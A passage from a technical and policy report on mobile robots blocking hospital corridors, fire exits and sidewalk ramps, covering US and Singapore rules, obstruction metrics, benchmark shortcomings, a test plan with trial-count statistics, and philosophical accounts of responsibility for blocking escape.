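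Singapore has similar guidance for its nursing homes in *AMR Deployment Guidelines for Existing Infrastructure Provisions*, by the public healthcare bodies MOHH and AIC and the engineering firm Hope Technik. The guide bars homes from designating a robot parking place that blocks a fire escape door or a firefighters' lift. In an emergency, the lift controls must release and open the lift so that a robot inside can get out. This requirement is more definite than PIN 69, which leaves the hospital to propose what the robot will do. But the guide's short fire section does not specify where the robot should go next, and a robot that stops just outside the lift could be in the firefighters' way.

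The Singapore rule, like the American one, is about designated parking places. A robot that breaks down in front of a fire escape door was not deliberately parked there, so the rule does not clearly apply to it.

### Exit routes in warehouses

The main US rule for warehouses is a federal workplace rule that forbids anyone to place materials or equipment in exit routes, "either permanently or temporarily". The exit access must also be at least 28 inches (0.71 m) wide at every point, and wider if the number of people requires it.

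A robot can meet one of these two requirements and violate the other. Suppose a robot 0.91 m wide stands against the shelves in a 2 m aisle that serves as exit access. It leaves 1.09 m, which is more than the minimum. But it is equipment in an exit route, so if standing there counts as being placed there, the employer has broken the rule. It is harder to argue that a robot driving through has been placed there. A cautious employer could allow robots to drive along an exit route as long as the required width stays clear, and treat every scheduled stop there as a violation. That is an interpretation, since the rule does not distinguish a moving robot from a pallet.

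The federal rules for forklifts and other powered industrial trucks assume that each one has an operator. An unattended truck must have its power off and its brakes set. A truck counts as unattended if its operator is 25 feet (7.6 m) or more away, or has left it and cannot see it. Applied literally to a driverless truck, the rule on unattended trucks would immobilize it wherever it was, possibly in a fire aisle. The same federal rules require employers to keep fire aisles and access to stairways clear.

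The US safety standard for driverless industrial vehicles, ANSI/ITSDF B56.5, apparently does not fill this gap. According to WBDG's manual, it makes no reference to the Life Safety Code, and R15.08, the standard for more autonomous robots, probably won't either. The manual treats R15.08 as unpublished, but its first part came out in 2020, so that prediction needs checking against the text. The manual also says that robots have gone into service without complying with the relevant codes, which put their owners at risk.

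A robot certified as complying with B56.5 is therefore likely to avoid collisions but may still block an exit. In veterans' hospitals, the architect and the transport consultant must also check the design against the fire codes. In a warehouse, the employer must keep the exits clear, whatever standard the robot's maker has followed.

### Sidewalks

Accessibility standards set minimum widths for sidewalks. The 2010 standards under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) require an accessible route to be at least 36 inches (0.91 m) wide, or 32 inches (0.81 m) for stretches of up to two feet. The US Access Board's 2023 guidelines for public streets set a minimum of 48 inches (1.22 m) for both sidewalks and curb ramps, but they are binding only where a federal agency has adopted them.

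A delivery robot 0.6 m wide, standing at the edge of a sidewalk, leaves 0.91 m clear only if the sidewalk is at least 1.51 m wide, and 1.22 m clear only if it is at least 1.82 m wide. On a curb ramp 1.22 m wide, the same robot leaves at most 0.62 m, which is too little for a wheelchair. The robot has no acceptable place to wait on such a ramp, which supports Emily Ackerman's doubt that a better map would solve the problem in Pittsburgh.

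However, these standards apply to sidewalk builders, not robot operators. Cities also have to keep accessible features in working order. The federal rule allows isolated or temporary interruptions for maintenance and repairs, but that exception doesn't cover a robot waiting to cross the road.

State laws on delivery robots do address operators, but mostly without numerical limits. Florida gives the robots the rights and duties of pedestrians. It also requires them to yield to pedestrians and bars them from unreasonably interfering with pedestrians or traffic. The duty to yield determines who goes first, so a robot that stops in front of a wheelchair user has yielded but may still be blocking the way, as Serve's robot did in West Hollywood. The ban on interference covers this better, but someone has to decide what is unreasonable.

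A draft ordinance in Miami-Dade County, Florida, would have barred robots from standing on a sidewalk for more than 30 minutes and from obstructing crosswalks, wheelchair ramps, hydrants or transit stops, according to Infobae's *Miami-Dade busca regular los robots de reparto con límites de velocidad* (2026). Operators would have paid $250 for most first violations and $500 for later ones. WLRN's *New regulations could be coming for delivery robots in Miami-Dade County* (2026) reports instead that robots would have had to "stay out of" crosswalks and wheelchair ramps. Infobae's version is more plausible because the draft also set a speed limit for robots in crosswalks.

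The 30-minute limit would have done little in the Pittsburgh cases, where the longest recorded wait was three traffic-light cycles. It also exempted robots in the middle of a delivery, which could include one waiting at a kerb. The clause on ramps would have been more useful, but operators had to report only incidents that caused injury or damage, so the county would seldom have heard about a blocked ramp unless somebody complained.

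Commissioners were due to vote on the draft on 17 November, but it stalled. Miami Today's *Cost barriers bury food delivery robot regulations* (2026) reported on 2 December that enforcement would cost more than the fees would raise, which the county's code does not allow. Infobae puts the estimated cost of two inspectors and a clerk at $251,773 a year. Covering this with fines alone would have required more than 500 repeat violations a year at $500 each.

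Other cities mostly control how many robots there are and where they operate. San Francisco banned them in 2017 but let at least one company test them, according to QMUL's *US Sidewalk robots get legal rights as pedestrians 2020*. CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve* reports that Chicago's pilot programme will expire in May 2027 unless the council ends it sooner or extends it. In early 2026, a Chicago alderman refused to let the robots expand further into his ward after residents complained, according to Futurism's *You've Been Served*.

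Glendale, California, approved a one-year pilot in September 2026 for two operators with 30 robots each. The city can cancel its agreements with them on 30 days' notice without cause. Butcher, in *Privacy Issues and Flock Cameras*, reports that council member Elen Asatryan pressed for shorter deadlines for responding to broken-down robots. Such a deadline would directly address unplanned stops, which the other rules mostly don't cover. Caps and bans reduce the number of robots that can get in someone's way, but they don't specify how a robot should behave at a curb ramp.

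### Rules written for things that stay put

Much of this wording ("placed", "parked", "unattended", "designated") assumes that a person puts an object somewhere and it stays there until a person removes it. An inspector can then measure the remaining corridor width and ask who left the object there. A robot's position changes from second to second, and software may have chosen it.

The rules rarely specify whether a required width applies while the robot is moving, or how long it can stop before it counts as parked. PIN 69 gives no time limit, while Miami-Dade's draft set one of 30 minutes. Even ten seconds could be too long for someone in a wheelchair waiting in the road.

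Limits on the length of each stop also fail to prevent repeated stops. Under a 30-minute limit, a robot could stand for 29 minutes, roll forward a metre and start again. Three robots could block the same stretch of sidewalk for an hour by taking turns of 20 minutes each, and none would exceed the limit. Width rules work better for several robots, provided that the inspector measures the space left for people and not the size of each robot. A time limit would have to apply to the place as well as to each robot, so the rule would have to cover all of the robots' movements and not only single stops.

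Until regulators settle these points, operators have to choose their own numbers and get the responsible authority to agree to them. The rules provide the following starting points.

| Rule | Place | Number or duty | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIN 69, from the Office of Statewide Health Planning and Development | Exit corridors in California hospitals | No parking, charging or staging | Behaviour; time, but without a number |
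| PIN 69 | Exit doors in California hospitals | At most half the required opening obstructed (1.82 m for a 0.91 m cart); path confirmed clear before entry | Width and behaviour |
| PIN 69 | California hospitals during a fire alarm | Fire doors delayed by at most 10 seconds, or 20 with closer detectors; carts go to holding rooms | Time and behaviour |
| Life Safety Code, 2012 edition | US hospital corridors | 1.52 m left clear; relocation plan; ordinary carts only if "in use" | Width and behaviour |
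| Veterans Affairs manual, from WBDG | US veterans' hospitals | No planned stop that restricts doors or corridors; 2.44 m kept from fire doors during an alarm | Behaviour and distance |
| Guidelines by MOHH, AIC and Hope Technik | Singapore nursing homes | No parking place that blocks a fire escape door or firefighters' lift | Behaviour |
| Federal workplace rules | Exit routes in US workplaces | No equipment placed there, even temporarily; exit access at least 0.71 m wide | Behaviour and width |
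| ADA standards, 2010 | Accessible routes in the US | 0.91 m, or 0.81 m for up to 0.61 m of length | Width |
| Access Board guidelines, 2023 | US sidewalks and curb ramps, where adopted | 1.22 m | Width |
| Florida state law | Sidewalks and crosswalks | Yield to pedestrians; no unreasonable interference | Behaviour |
| Miami-Dade draft, as reported by Infobae; buried over cost | Sidewalks, crosswalks and wheelchair ramps | No standing for over 30 minutes, with exceptions; no obstructing ramps or crosswalks | Time and behaviour |

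## Measuring obstruction and testing for it

A required width or time limit is useful only if someone can check whether a robot complied with it. Four measures cover most of what an operator or inspector needs: the clear width at a point, how long that width is too small, how much longer a person takes to get through, and whether a body of a given width can still reach an exit. Researchers who score robots on how they move among people rarely use any of these measures.

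### Clear width

For a cart of width *b* standing parallel to the walls of a corridor of width *W*, at a distance *d* from one of them, the clear width is

*c* = max(*d*, *W* − *b* − *d*)

The table applies this to the 0.91 m cart in the 2.44 m corridor. It compares the result with the 1.52 m (5 feet) that the Life Safety Code requires beside some equipment, the 0.91 m that US accessibility standards require for a wheelchair route, and the width of a hospital bed, about 1 m.

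| Position of the cart | Clear width | 1.52 m requirement | Bed | Wheelchair route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flush against the wall | 1.53 m | Met, with nothing to spare | Passes | Wide enough |
| 0.10 m off the wall | 1.43 m | Broken | Passes | Wide enough |
| One corner touching the wall, turned by 10° | 1.28 m | Broken | Passes | Wide enough |
| In the middle | 0.765 m | Broken | Blocked | Too narrow |

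The apparent 1 cm gap between the cart and the wall comes from rounding, so a cart that strays by half an inch, the path tolerance in the Veterans Affairs manual, breaks the requirement. To keep its carts 0.10 m off the wall and still leave 1.52 m clear, a hospital needs carts no wider than 0.82 m.

The third row applies to a cart 1.5 m long. A cart of length *L* turned by an angle *θ* takes up *b* cos *θ* + *L* sin *θ* of the corridor's width, which is 1.16 m at 10°. A robot that stops halfway through a swerve can take up much more of the corridor than its own width.

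When the cart is in the middle of the corridor, it leaves a gap of 0.765 m on each side. A walking frame is commonly about 0.65 m wide, so someone using one can get through with about 6 cm to spare on each side. Some wheelchairs would also fit, but with little room for the user's hands on the wheels. The gap is narrower than 0.81 m, the minimum that the accessibility standards set even for short stretches. Frames, wheelchairs and beds vary in width, so a hospital should measure the widest ones it uses.

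Clear width measures the gap at one point along a corridor at one moment. It does not show how long the gap stays narrow, whether anyone needs to pass through it, or whether it lines up with the next gap.

### Time below the required width

The simplest way to include time is to add up every moment at which the clear width at a place is below the required width *w*:

*T* = total time for which *c*(*t*) < *w*

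A moving cart also adds to this total. A 1.5 m cart rolling down the middle of the corridor narrows each point for 1.5 seconds at 1 m/s and for 5 seconds at 0.3 m/s. The operator should calculate *T* for each place as well as for each robot, because several robots can block the same door one after another.

The total does not distinguish many short stops from one long one. Ninety stops of ten seconds and a single stop of fifteen minutes both total 900 seconds, though few people would notice the short stops and a patient on a bed might be stuck behind the long one. The longest unbroken spell therefore needs its own entry. Calculating *T* for more than one width also helps. A cart 0.10 m off the wall adds to the time below 1.52 m but not to the time below 0.91 m, while a cart in the middle adds to both, so the second total shows when a wheelchair user would have had trouble.

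Most operators could compute these figures from the robots' position logs and a floor plan, without filming anyone. The figures would understate the obstruction wherever a trolley or bed stood opposite the robot, unless the software also used the robot's sensor readings.

*T* is the same whether the blocked corridor is empty at three in the morning or crowded at visiting time. This overstates the harm from ordinary delay, but it is right for egress, because the corridor has to be open before anyone knows they will need it.

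### Extra travel time

Delay to people needs a comparison with the same scene without the robot:

extra time = time taken with the robot − time taken without it

Hirose, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *SACSoN*, used a similar comparison to train robots to be unobtrusive. They compared how a person acted with how that person would have acted if the robot had not entered the space, and called the difference the "counterfactual perturbation".

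Nobody can walk through the same scene both with and without the robot, so one of the two times is always an estimate. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* (2026) edited videos to show a robot behaving differently, but left the pedestrians' movements unchanged because there was no way to predict how they would have responded. In a test, the same people can walk the same route several times with and without the robot, in random order. Adding some walks past a porter with a trolley would show how much of the delay is specific to the robot.

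Extra travel time can be tiny even when an obstacle nearly closes the way. Jia, Feliciani and colleagues (2019), in *Experimental study on the evading behavior of individual pedestrians*, put a wall of cardboard boxes in the middle of a 3 m corridor and had 32 male students aged 20 to 25 walk past it one at a time. They widened the wall in steps, which shrank the gap on each side from 1.29 m to 0.66 m, probably too narrow for a wheelchair user. Average walking speed was 1.43 m/s with no obstacle and 1.38 m/s with the widest one, a difference within the normal variation between walkers. Over the 12.5 m filmed, the slower speed adds about 0.3 seconds, not counting the slightly longer path.

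Someone who turns back because a robot is blocking the way has no arrival time, so a spreadsheet of extra travel times will usually leave that person out. Testers have to count such people separately. They also have to note where each delay happened, because a five-second delay is much less serious in a hallway than in the road.

### Whether an exit is still reachable

Checking one cross-section at a time can miss a blockage that two robots create together. Suppose two carts stand against opposite walls of the 2.44 m corridor, with 0.5 m of corridor between the end of one and the start of the other. Every cross-section has a clear width of at least 1.53 m. But anyone going through has to pass between the carts' nearest corners, which are 0.62 m apart across the corridor. The gap between those corners is therefore √(0.62² + 0.5²), or about 0.80 m, which is too narrow for a bed.

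A reachability check would detect this. It treats a person, wheelchair or bed as a disc of diameter *w* and looks for a path to the exit that is wide enough for the disc all the way. Software enlarges every wall and obstacle on the floor plan by *w*/2, then searches the remaining space for a route that a single point can follow. Repeating the search with larger discs gives the widest body that can still get out, about 0.80 m in this example.

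A disc can turn corners that a bed more than two metres long cannot, so for beds the search has to include heading as well as position. The check also ignores how far the person must go. If a robot blocks the nearest stairway but another exit is open at the far end of the building, the check still returns "reachable". It is better to run the check for each exit separately and record the extra distance.

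### What the usual benchmarks register

Roboticists use benchmarks, sets of standard encounters with scoring rules, to compare navigation software. Francis and colleagues noted that recent reviews had found close to a hundred metrics in use. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a survey of robots trained by trial and error, counted which metrics researchers report. Success rate appeared in 65% of the surveyed papers, collision rate in 57%, navigation time in 34%, distance from people in 30% and path length in 9%. Yielding or queuing appeared only once or twice.

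Suppose a robot stops in a doorway for 40 seconds while a wheelchair user waits 1.5 m away, then drives on and reaches its goal just within a 60-second limit. By these measures, the run is a success with no collision, the shortest possible path and no intrusion into the person's 1.2 m of personal space. Only the navigation time is poor, and it measures the robot's delay, not the wheelchair user's.

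Current research still mostly scores robots this way. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) uses success, timeouts, collisions, time to goal, smoothness and the share of the trajectory spent more than 0.5 m from everyone. None of these measures people's delay. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) adds a "yielding score", the percentage of time the robot is almost stationary when someone is in the zone in front of it. This is sensible for preventing collisions, but a robot also gets the maximum score if it stands in a doorway facing a person who wants to come through.

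A timeout can show that a robot got stuck, but not where it stood or whether anyone needed to pass. Some researchers also exclude timed-out runs from the social scores. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) computes its social metrics only over successful runs, on the grounds that collisions and timeouts are already reported elsewhere and would dominate the measures of comfort. This is reasonable for studying comfort, but it removes the runs most likely to include a long obstruction.

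Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues (2026), in *RESONATE*, kept those runs in, and their results show that the social scores can be misleading. They tested eight versions of navigation software on a real robot, running each version five times in each of eight encounters with people, for a total of 320 runs. Of the 42 failures, 24 were timeouts and only seven were collisions with a person. In one encounter, the robot had to turn a tight corner into a passage as somebody came out. One version, SFM-DWA, failed four of its five runs there because it stopped at the corner just as the person appeared.

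Yet SFM-DWA had the best scores of all eight versions in that encounter for distance from people and for "social work", a measure of how strongly the robot would repel people in a standard model of crowds. This may be partly because both scores are averages over the run. If a robot stands still for most of a minute and the person is close for only a few seconds, the time when the person is farther away improves the average. Participants, however, rated SFM-DWA third for safety and gave it the lowest possible score for naturalness and the lowest rating overall.

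Measuring people's own movement works better, but the choice of measure matters. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026), 45 people walked back and forth along a 2 m wide hallway while a robot came the other way. With the baseline software, participants described the robot as "almost always in my way". Their path irregularity, the amount of unnecessary turning per metre, did not differ significantly between that software and the four alternatives. Their average acceleration was significantly higher with the baseline than with three of the alternatives, so they were changing speed more abruptly. A person who stops and waits turns very little, which may be why acceleration differed significantly and path irregularity did not.

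Productivity is closer to what an inspector needs. *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (2026) measures it by the goals that people reach per second, as well as those the robot reaches. If a robot adds five seconds to a trip that normally takes ten, the person's rate falls from 0.10 to 0.07 goals per second, even if the robot behaved politely.

### Comparing metrics with people's ratings

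Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025), in *Metrics vs Surveys*, tested whether a few standard metrics could replace asking people. They used 24 runs of a real robot, three in each of eight encounters. They calculated eleven metrics for each run and asked 70 people to watch overhead animations of the runs and rate the robot's unobtrusiveness, friendliness, smoothness and foresight in avoiding people.

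The researchers sorted the runs into two groups by their metrics and, separately, by their ratings. They compared the two groupings using an index on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. With all eleven metrics, the index was −0.04. They then tried all 2,047 combinations of metrics. The best reached 0.54 and combined the robot's average speed, social work per second, distance from the nearest person, and time spent in people's intimate and personal space. Individually, the metrics that best matched the ratings were distance from the nearest person, the robot's average speed, time to goal, and time spent in people's intimate space or in the "social" zone beyond personal space. Social work and path length matched the ratings poorly.

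The figure of 0.54 is probably too high, because the best of 2,047 combinations, chosen on only 24 runs, will agree with the ratings partly by luck. More importantly for obstruction, the viewers did not have to get past the robot. The study defined unobtrusiveness as moving without people noticing, so a robot that stopped across a fire door could still count as unobtrusive. None of the eleven metrics measured a person's delay or the room left to pass, so the study cannot show whether such a metric would have matched the ratings better.

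Asking the people who were there is an improvement only if the questions cover obstruction. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, asked walkers about comfort, smoothness, distance and speed, but not whether they had been able to get by. *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* (2025) describes a metric learned from people's ratings of whole trajectories. Such a metric could in principle penalize blocking if the raters see how the robot affected someone who needed to pass.

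### A hospital protocol and a gate-crossing experiment

*Navigation benchmarking for autonomous mobile robots in hospital environment* (Rondoni, Scotto di Luzio and colleagues, 2024) describes a test protocol for hospitals. A robot drives back and forth along a 5 m line in four sets of tests: with no obstacles, with one or two stationary obstacles, with a moving obstacle, and with both kinds at once. The speeds are 0.2, 0.6 and 1 m/s, and the stationary obstacles are squares of 0.03 to 0.60 m. Each arrangement is tested three times.

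The protocol records completion time, path length, errors in the final position and heading, success rate, smallest distance from an obstacle, and the share of time spent at cruising speed. The researchers tried it on two robots in a mock hospital ward, using the other robot under remote control as the moving obstacle. They reported high success rates, though performance tended to worsen as speed increased. All the measures describe the robot's own performance, so a robot could pass without anyone learning whether a nurse could have got past it.

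The protocol would be easy to extend. Motion-capture cameras already record where the robot and the obstacles are, so a tester could calculate the clear width at every moment. A tester could also replace the second robot with a person pushing a bed and time how long the bed takes.

A gate-crossing experiment measured the effect on people more directly. In it, 28 participants walked together through a gate 2.2 m wide, either without a machine, with a humanoid robot about as tall as a seated wheelchair user, or with a powered wheelchair that stood in for a partly automated one. Expert operators controlled both machines. The wheelchair ran at two speeds, which made four conditions, each with five runs. The main measure was the time between the first and last pedestrian passing the gate, divided by the number of pedestrians.

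This time rose significantly when either machine was in the crowd, and more with the humanoid than with the wheelchair. People close to a machine also walked more slowly. Of the participants who changed their place in the order, more than 80% let the wheelchair go first, while more than 80% overtook the humanoid. The wheelchair had a visible human driver, which may explain why people let it go first.

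The experiment shows that a robot can slow a crowd even when it keeps moving and a skilled person is steering it. It does not show how a stopped robot would affect the crowd, or how the same crowd would move through a doorway 0.9 m wide. Dividing the total time by the number of people also does not show who waited. None of the participants had a mobility impairment.

### A test plan

Francis and colleagues recommend basing test scenarios on problems seen in real use, especially frequent or dangerous ones. The recorded cases suggest five such scenarios. The failure conditions below leave the limits open for the operator to agree with the responsible authority. They should do this before testing starts, because choosing the limits afterwards makes it too easy to pass.

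| Test | Set-up | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Doorway | The robot goes through a door as a walker, a wheelchair or a bed arrives from the other side | The robot stops in the opening, or the person waits longer than the limit |
| Blind corner | The robot turns into a passage as someone comes out | The corner stays narrower than the required width for longer than the limit |
| Oncoming wheelchair | A wheelchair user meets the robot in the narrowest part of its route | The user has to reverse, or the robot never leaves a wide enough gap |
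| Stalled robot | A tester cuts the drive power or the network connection at the worst points on the route | Staff have not reopened the way within the limit, counted from the stall |
| Several robots | The whole fleet gets the same order at once, or finds its route closed | A bed or wheelchair cannot reach an exit for longer than the limit |

In the doorway and corner tests, the tester should vary the person's arrival time in small steps. SFM-DWA stopped when a person appeared in the middle of its turn, but it might have done well if the person had appeared a second earlier or later. The wheelchair test should let the user move to either side, since Serve's robot in West Hollywood got in Mark Chaney's way by trying to yield and then stopping.

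The stalled-robot test mainly tests the staff. It should include a night shift and a fully loaded cart, and nobody on the ward should know when it will happen. The fleet test gives every robot the same order to imitate the error that sent Coco's robots onto the same stretch of sidewalk in Chicago.

Every test also needs a record of whether the robot finished its job, because a robot that never leaves its charging station would otherwise pass. A supervisor should be ready to stop the robot, as Francis and colleagues advise for untested software. They also report anecdotes from researchers that people unfamiliar with robots were less forgiving of robots' mistakes than roboticists were, and that the staff who looked after the robots were the most forgiving. This is a good reason not to use the robot's own technicians as the pedestrians.

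### How many trials are enough

A robot that passes every trial may still fail in use. If it fails with probability *p* each time, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a robot completes *n* trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0, and the approximation is good once *n* is more than about 30. At this confidence level, it takes 30 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below about 10%, 300 to show that it is below 1%, and 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

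Published tests are much smaller. Rondoni and colleagues' protocol uses three trials per arrangement, and by the exact formula, three successes in three trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%. *RESONATE* uses five, which lowers that limit to 45%. One version of the software in *RESONATE* succeeded in all 40 of its runs, so its failure rate is at most about 7% for that mixture of encounters, but it could still be as high as 45% in the tight corner.

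Whether a failure rate counts as low depends on how often the robot is exposed to the situation. If robots pass through a hospital doorway 100 times a day, a 1% failure rate means an average of one blockage a day. Completing 300 trials of each of the five tests without a failure would rule out a higher rate. At two minutes per trial, this would take 50 hours, which is feasible. Showing that the doorway is blocked less than once a year would take about 110,000 passes without a failure, or three years of normal operation. No test programme will do this, so operators also need to keep logging obstructions after the robots go into service.

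A failure raises the bound. One failure in 300 trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.6%. Testers can fix the software and start again, but the earlier successes then no longer count in full, because they came from a robot running different software.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred passes with the same technician walking at the same speed are closer to one trial repeated 300 times. Errors that affect a whole fleet also make trials less independent, so ten robots running for one day with the same faulty map do not provide ten separate pieces of evidence.

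### Why average delay is misleading

An operator who compares robots by average delay may choose one that blocks somebody for minutes over one that never really blocks anyone. Suppose 1,000 people walk past a robot, and it delays 990 of them by one second, nine by ten seconds and one by ten minutes. Its average delay is 1.7 seconds. A second robot that delays everybody by two seconds has a worse average.

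Percentiles help only if enough people are affected. Suppose 2% of the people in a corridor use wheelchairs and have to wait two minutes for the robot to move, while everyone else loses 0.3 seconds. The average delay is 2.7 seconds, and the median and even the 95th percentile are 0.3 seconds, so the usual summary doesn't show that the robot blocked every wheelchair user.

Many studies leave out the people worst affected by obstruction. Jia and colleagues' walkers were all young men, the 30 volunteers in *RESONATE* were between 20 and 40, and the average age in Goyal and colleagues' hallway study was 22. A test report should therefore give the longest delay and the number of people who turned back, with separate results for wheelchairs, walking frames and beds. Each of these groups needs enough trials of its own, because 300 successful passes by people on foot cannot be used to estimate how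 often the robot blocks a wheelchair.

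## Deciding which harms count against the robot

Measurements can show how long a robot narrowed a doorway, but whoever writes the rule must first decide which consequences it should cover. Three invented cases show why this is difficult:

- A robot stops in the only exit from a room. A fire starts, and smoke injures the person behind the robot.
- A robot stands on a curb ramp. A wheelchair user goes round it by the road, and a driver hits them.
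- A robot stops in one of a room's two exits for ten minutes. Nobody wants to leave during that time, so nobody loses a second.

In the smoke case, the robot produces no smoke and touches nobody. In the ramp case, the wheelchair user and the driver are intervening agents, people whose own actions come between the robot's obstruction and the injury. In the spare-exit case, nobody is injured, though someone could have been if a fire had closed the other exit.

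An engineer who counts only the injuries a robot inflicts directly would accept all three, but the robot would have to foresee fires and careless drivers if the engineer counted every harm that would not have happened without it.

### Preventing an escape

In the smoke case, the robot prevents the person's escape, which would have prevented the injury. Philosophers call this double prevention, and they disagree about whether it makes the robot a cause of the injury.

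Skow (2022), in *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, discusses two well-known examples that support opposite conclusions about whether removing an obstacle to an outcome counts as causing it. In Ned Hall's example, a fighter pilot is about to receive orders to shoot down a bomber when a malfunction makes the fighter plane explode, and the bomber goes on to destroy its target. The malfunction doesn't seem to be a cause of the destruction, even though the target would have survived if the malfunction hadn't happened. In Jonathan Schaffer's example, pulling a gun's trigger obviously causes the shot, even though it only moves aside a catch, called the sear, that was holding back the spring that drives the striker.

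There are three main arguments against counting double prevention as causation. First, causes seem to reach their effects through an unbroken chain of neighbouring events, and no such chain links the robot to the smoke in someone's lungs. Second, a cause of a cause should itself be a cause. Suppose Billy runs to catch a falling branch before it breaks a bottle, but trips on the way. His running caused the trip, so if the trip caused the bottle to break, his running did too, which is absurd. Third, the robot is linked to the injury only through an escape that never happened, and many philosophers deny that an event that never happened can cause anything.

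The argument in favour is that the injury depends on the robot, since the person would have walked out if it had not been there. Some philosophers think such dependence between events is enough for causation, so for them the missing chain doesn't matter. James Woodward thinks people see double prevention as causation when the dependence is stable, meaning that it would survive many changes in the circumstances. The robot would then look like a cause if it blocked the only exit from a small room, and less like one if the person had several ways out and might have been too slow anyway. Skow disagrees, and gives examples in which the dependence is fragile but the act still seems to be a cause.

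Skow argues that double prevention is causation only if it interrupts something that is already preventing the harm. The sear was already holding back the spring when the shooter pulled the trigger. The fighter pilot had not yet begun to stop the bomber, so the malfunction did not interrupt a prevention already under way. By this test, a robot that was standing in the exit before the fire began is not a cause of the injury, because the person had not begun to escape.

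The distinction would make a poor safety rule, though it is a plausible account of causation. Suppose a closed automatic fire door is holding back smoke and opens for a robot. Under the distinction, the robot is a cause of any injury from the smoke because it interrupted a protection that was already working. Now suppose the door normally stands open, and a robot in the doorway keeps it from closing when the alarm sounds. The robot is then not a cause, because the door had not yet held back any smoke. The smoke and the injuries could be identical in the two cases, and California's notice on hospital carts rightly covers both.

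### Doing harm and allowing it

Many people think it is worse to do harm than to allow it. Holding someone under water is worse than failing to pull them out. If a robot blocks an escape route during a fire, its operator might therefore argue that the fire did the harm and the robot only stood there.

Philippa Foot's influential account of the distinction between doing and allowing does not clearly settle the matter. According to Woollard's *Doing and allowing, threats and sequences* (2008), the best version of the account holds that an agent brings about an outcome if and only if their behaviour is part of the sequence leading to it. Woollard finds this promising but incomplete, because it does not explain what makes a condition part of the sequence. The robot in the exit needs such an explanation, because it is relevant to the injury, yet one could describe the whole sequence from the fire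 to the injured lungs without mentioning it.

*Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (McMahan, 1993) offers a more specific test for whether removing a protection counts as killing or letting die. It is killing if the protection was already operative, complete and self-sustaining, and letting die if the protection was still in progress and needed more help from the person removing it. A clear exit is complete and needs nothing further from the robot, which suggests that blocking it is closer to killing. However, an exit may not be "operative" before anyone has tried to use it.

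Another possible view treats preventing a rescue as a category of its own. On this view, preventing a rescue does harm, because it takes away something the victim would otherwise have had, but it is morally no worse than letting the victim die. The operator could then no longer say that the robot did nothing, but could still say that blocking an exit is less serious than running someone over.

Helen Frowe's book *Defensive Killing* (2014) deals with obstructors directly. *Material contribution, responsibility, and liability*, an essay on the book, illustrates Frowe's view with a man called Ollie, who sits on a path and stops Vicky from escaping a runaway cart. Ollie did not push the cart, and if it kills Vicky, he will not have killed her. But Frowe considers him an indirect threat rather than a mere bystander, because Vicky could easily escape if he were not there. She thinks he must bear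 some burden to avoid blocking Vicky, though a smaller one than someone would have to bear to avoid pushing the cart at her.

In the essay, Ollie's responsibility can also change while he sits still. At first he doesn't know about the cart and couldn't reasonably be expected to. Once he sees it and could easily move, he becomes responsible for the continuing threat if he stays. The same applies to the operator of a robot that stops in a doorway before an alarm. Stopping there may have been reasonable, but leaving the robot there after the alarm is not. The operator also can't avoid responsibility by not connecting the robot to the alarm, since a hospital can reasonably be expected to know that alarms happen.

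These philosophers disagree about how serious it is to block someone's escape, but an engineer rarely needs to settle that. Even the weaker duty that Frowe assigns to Ollie requires more than a trivial sacrifice, and having a robot wait elsewhere usually delays its delivery by only a minute or two. The question becomes difficult only when clearing the way would endanger somebody, for instance if a heavy cart had to reverse into a crowd.

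### When other people act in between

The causal chain is easier to follow in the ramp case than in the smoke case. The wheelchair user sees the robot and turns into the road, and the car hits them. It is still hard to decide whether this harm counts against the robot, because two people made choices along the way and the driver may have been speeding.

Under US negligence law, someone who creates a danger can generally still be liable when another person's later act is a foreseeable result of that danger, even if the other person was also at fault. An extraordinary act that nobody could reasonably have expected may relieve the person who created the danger of liability. If a robot blocks a ramp, it is easy to foresee that a wheelchair user might go into the road to get around it and that a driver might not notice them in time. It would be much harder to foresee a driver deliberately running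 them down.

Criminal law has also dealt with double prevention. Skow recounts the case of Judge Tally, who knew that the Skelton brothers were riding to kill a man named Ross and that somebody had sent Ross a warning by telegram. Tally telegraphed the operator not to deliver it, and the brothers killed Ross. Skow's test implies that Tally did not cause the death, because the warning had not yet begun to protect Ross. Alabama's supreme court nevertheless held Tally an accomplice. The case shows that a court can hold someone responsible for removing another person's chance of escape, though it offers little guidance on negligent robot operators because Tally wanted Ross dead.

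Foreseeability in law usually concerns kinds of events. A hospital can foresee a fire some day, although nobody can predict that one will start at 3:10 this afternoon. The software that chooses a robot's next movement contains no such general information unless an engineer has supplied it.

### Counting the moves a robot takes away

One can measure how much a robot restricted what a person could do, instead of tracing an injury back to the robot. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023) introduced such a measure, called feasible action-space reduction (FeAR), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*.

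The 2023 version places people and machines, which the researchers call agents, on a grid. Each agent can stay put or move one to four cells up, down, left or right, which gives 17 possible actions. An action is feasible if it does not lead to a collision or take the agent off the map. To find how much agent *i* restricts agent *j*, one counts *j*'s feasible actions twice, with everyone else's actions unchanged:

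FeAR = (*n*expected − *n*actual) / (*n*expected + *ε*)

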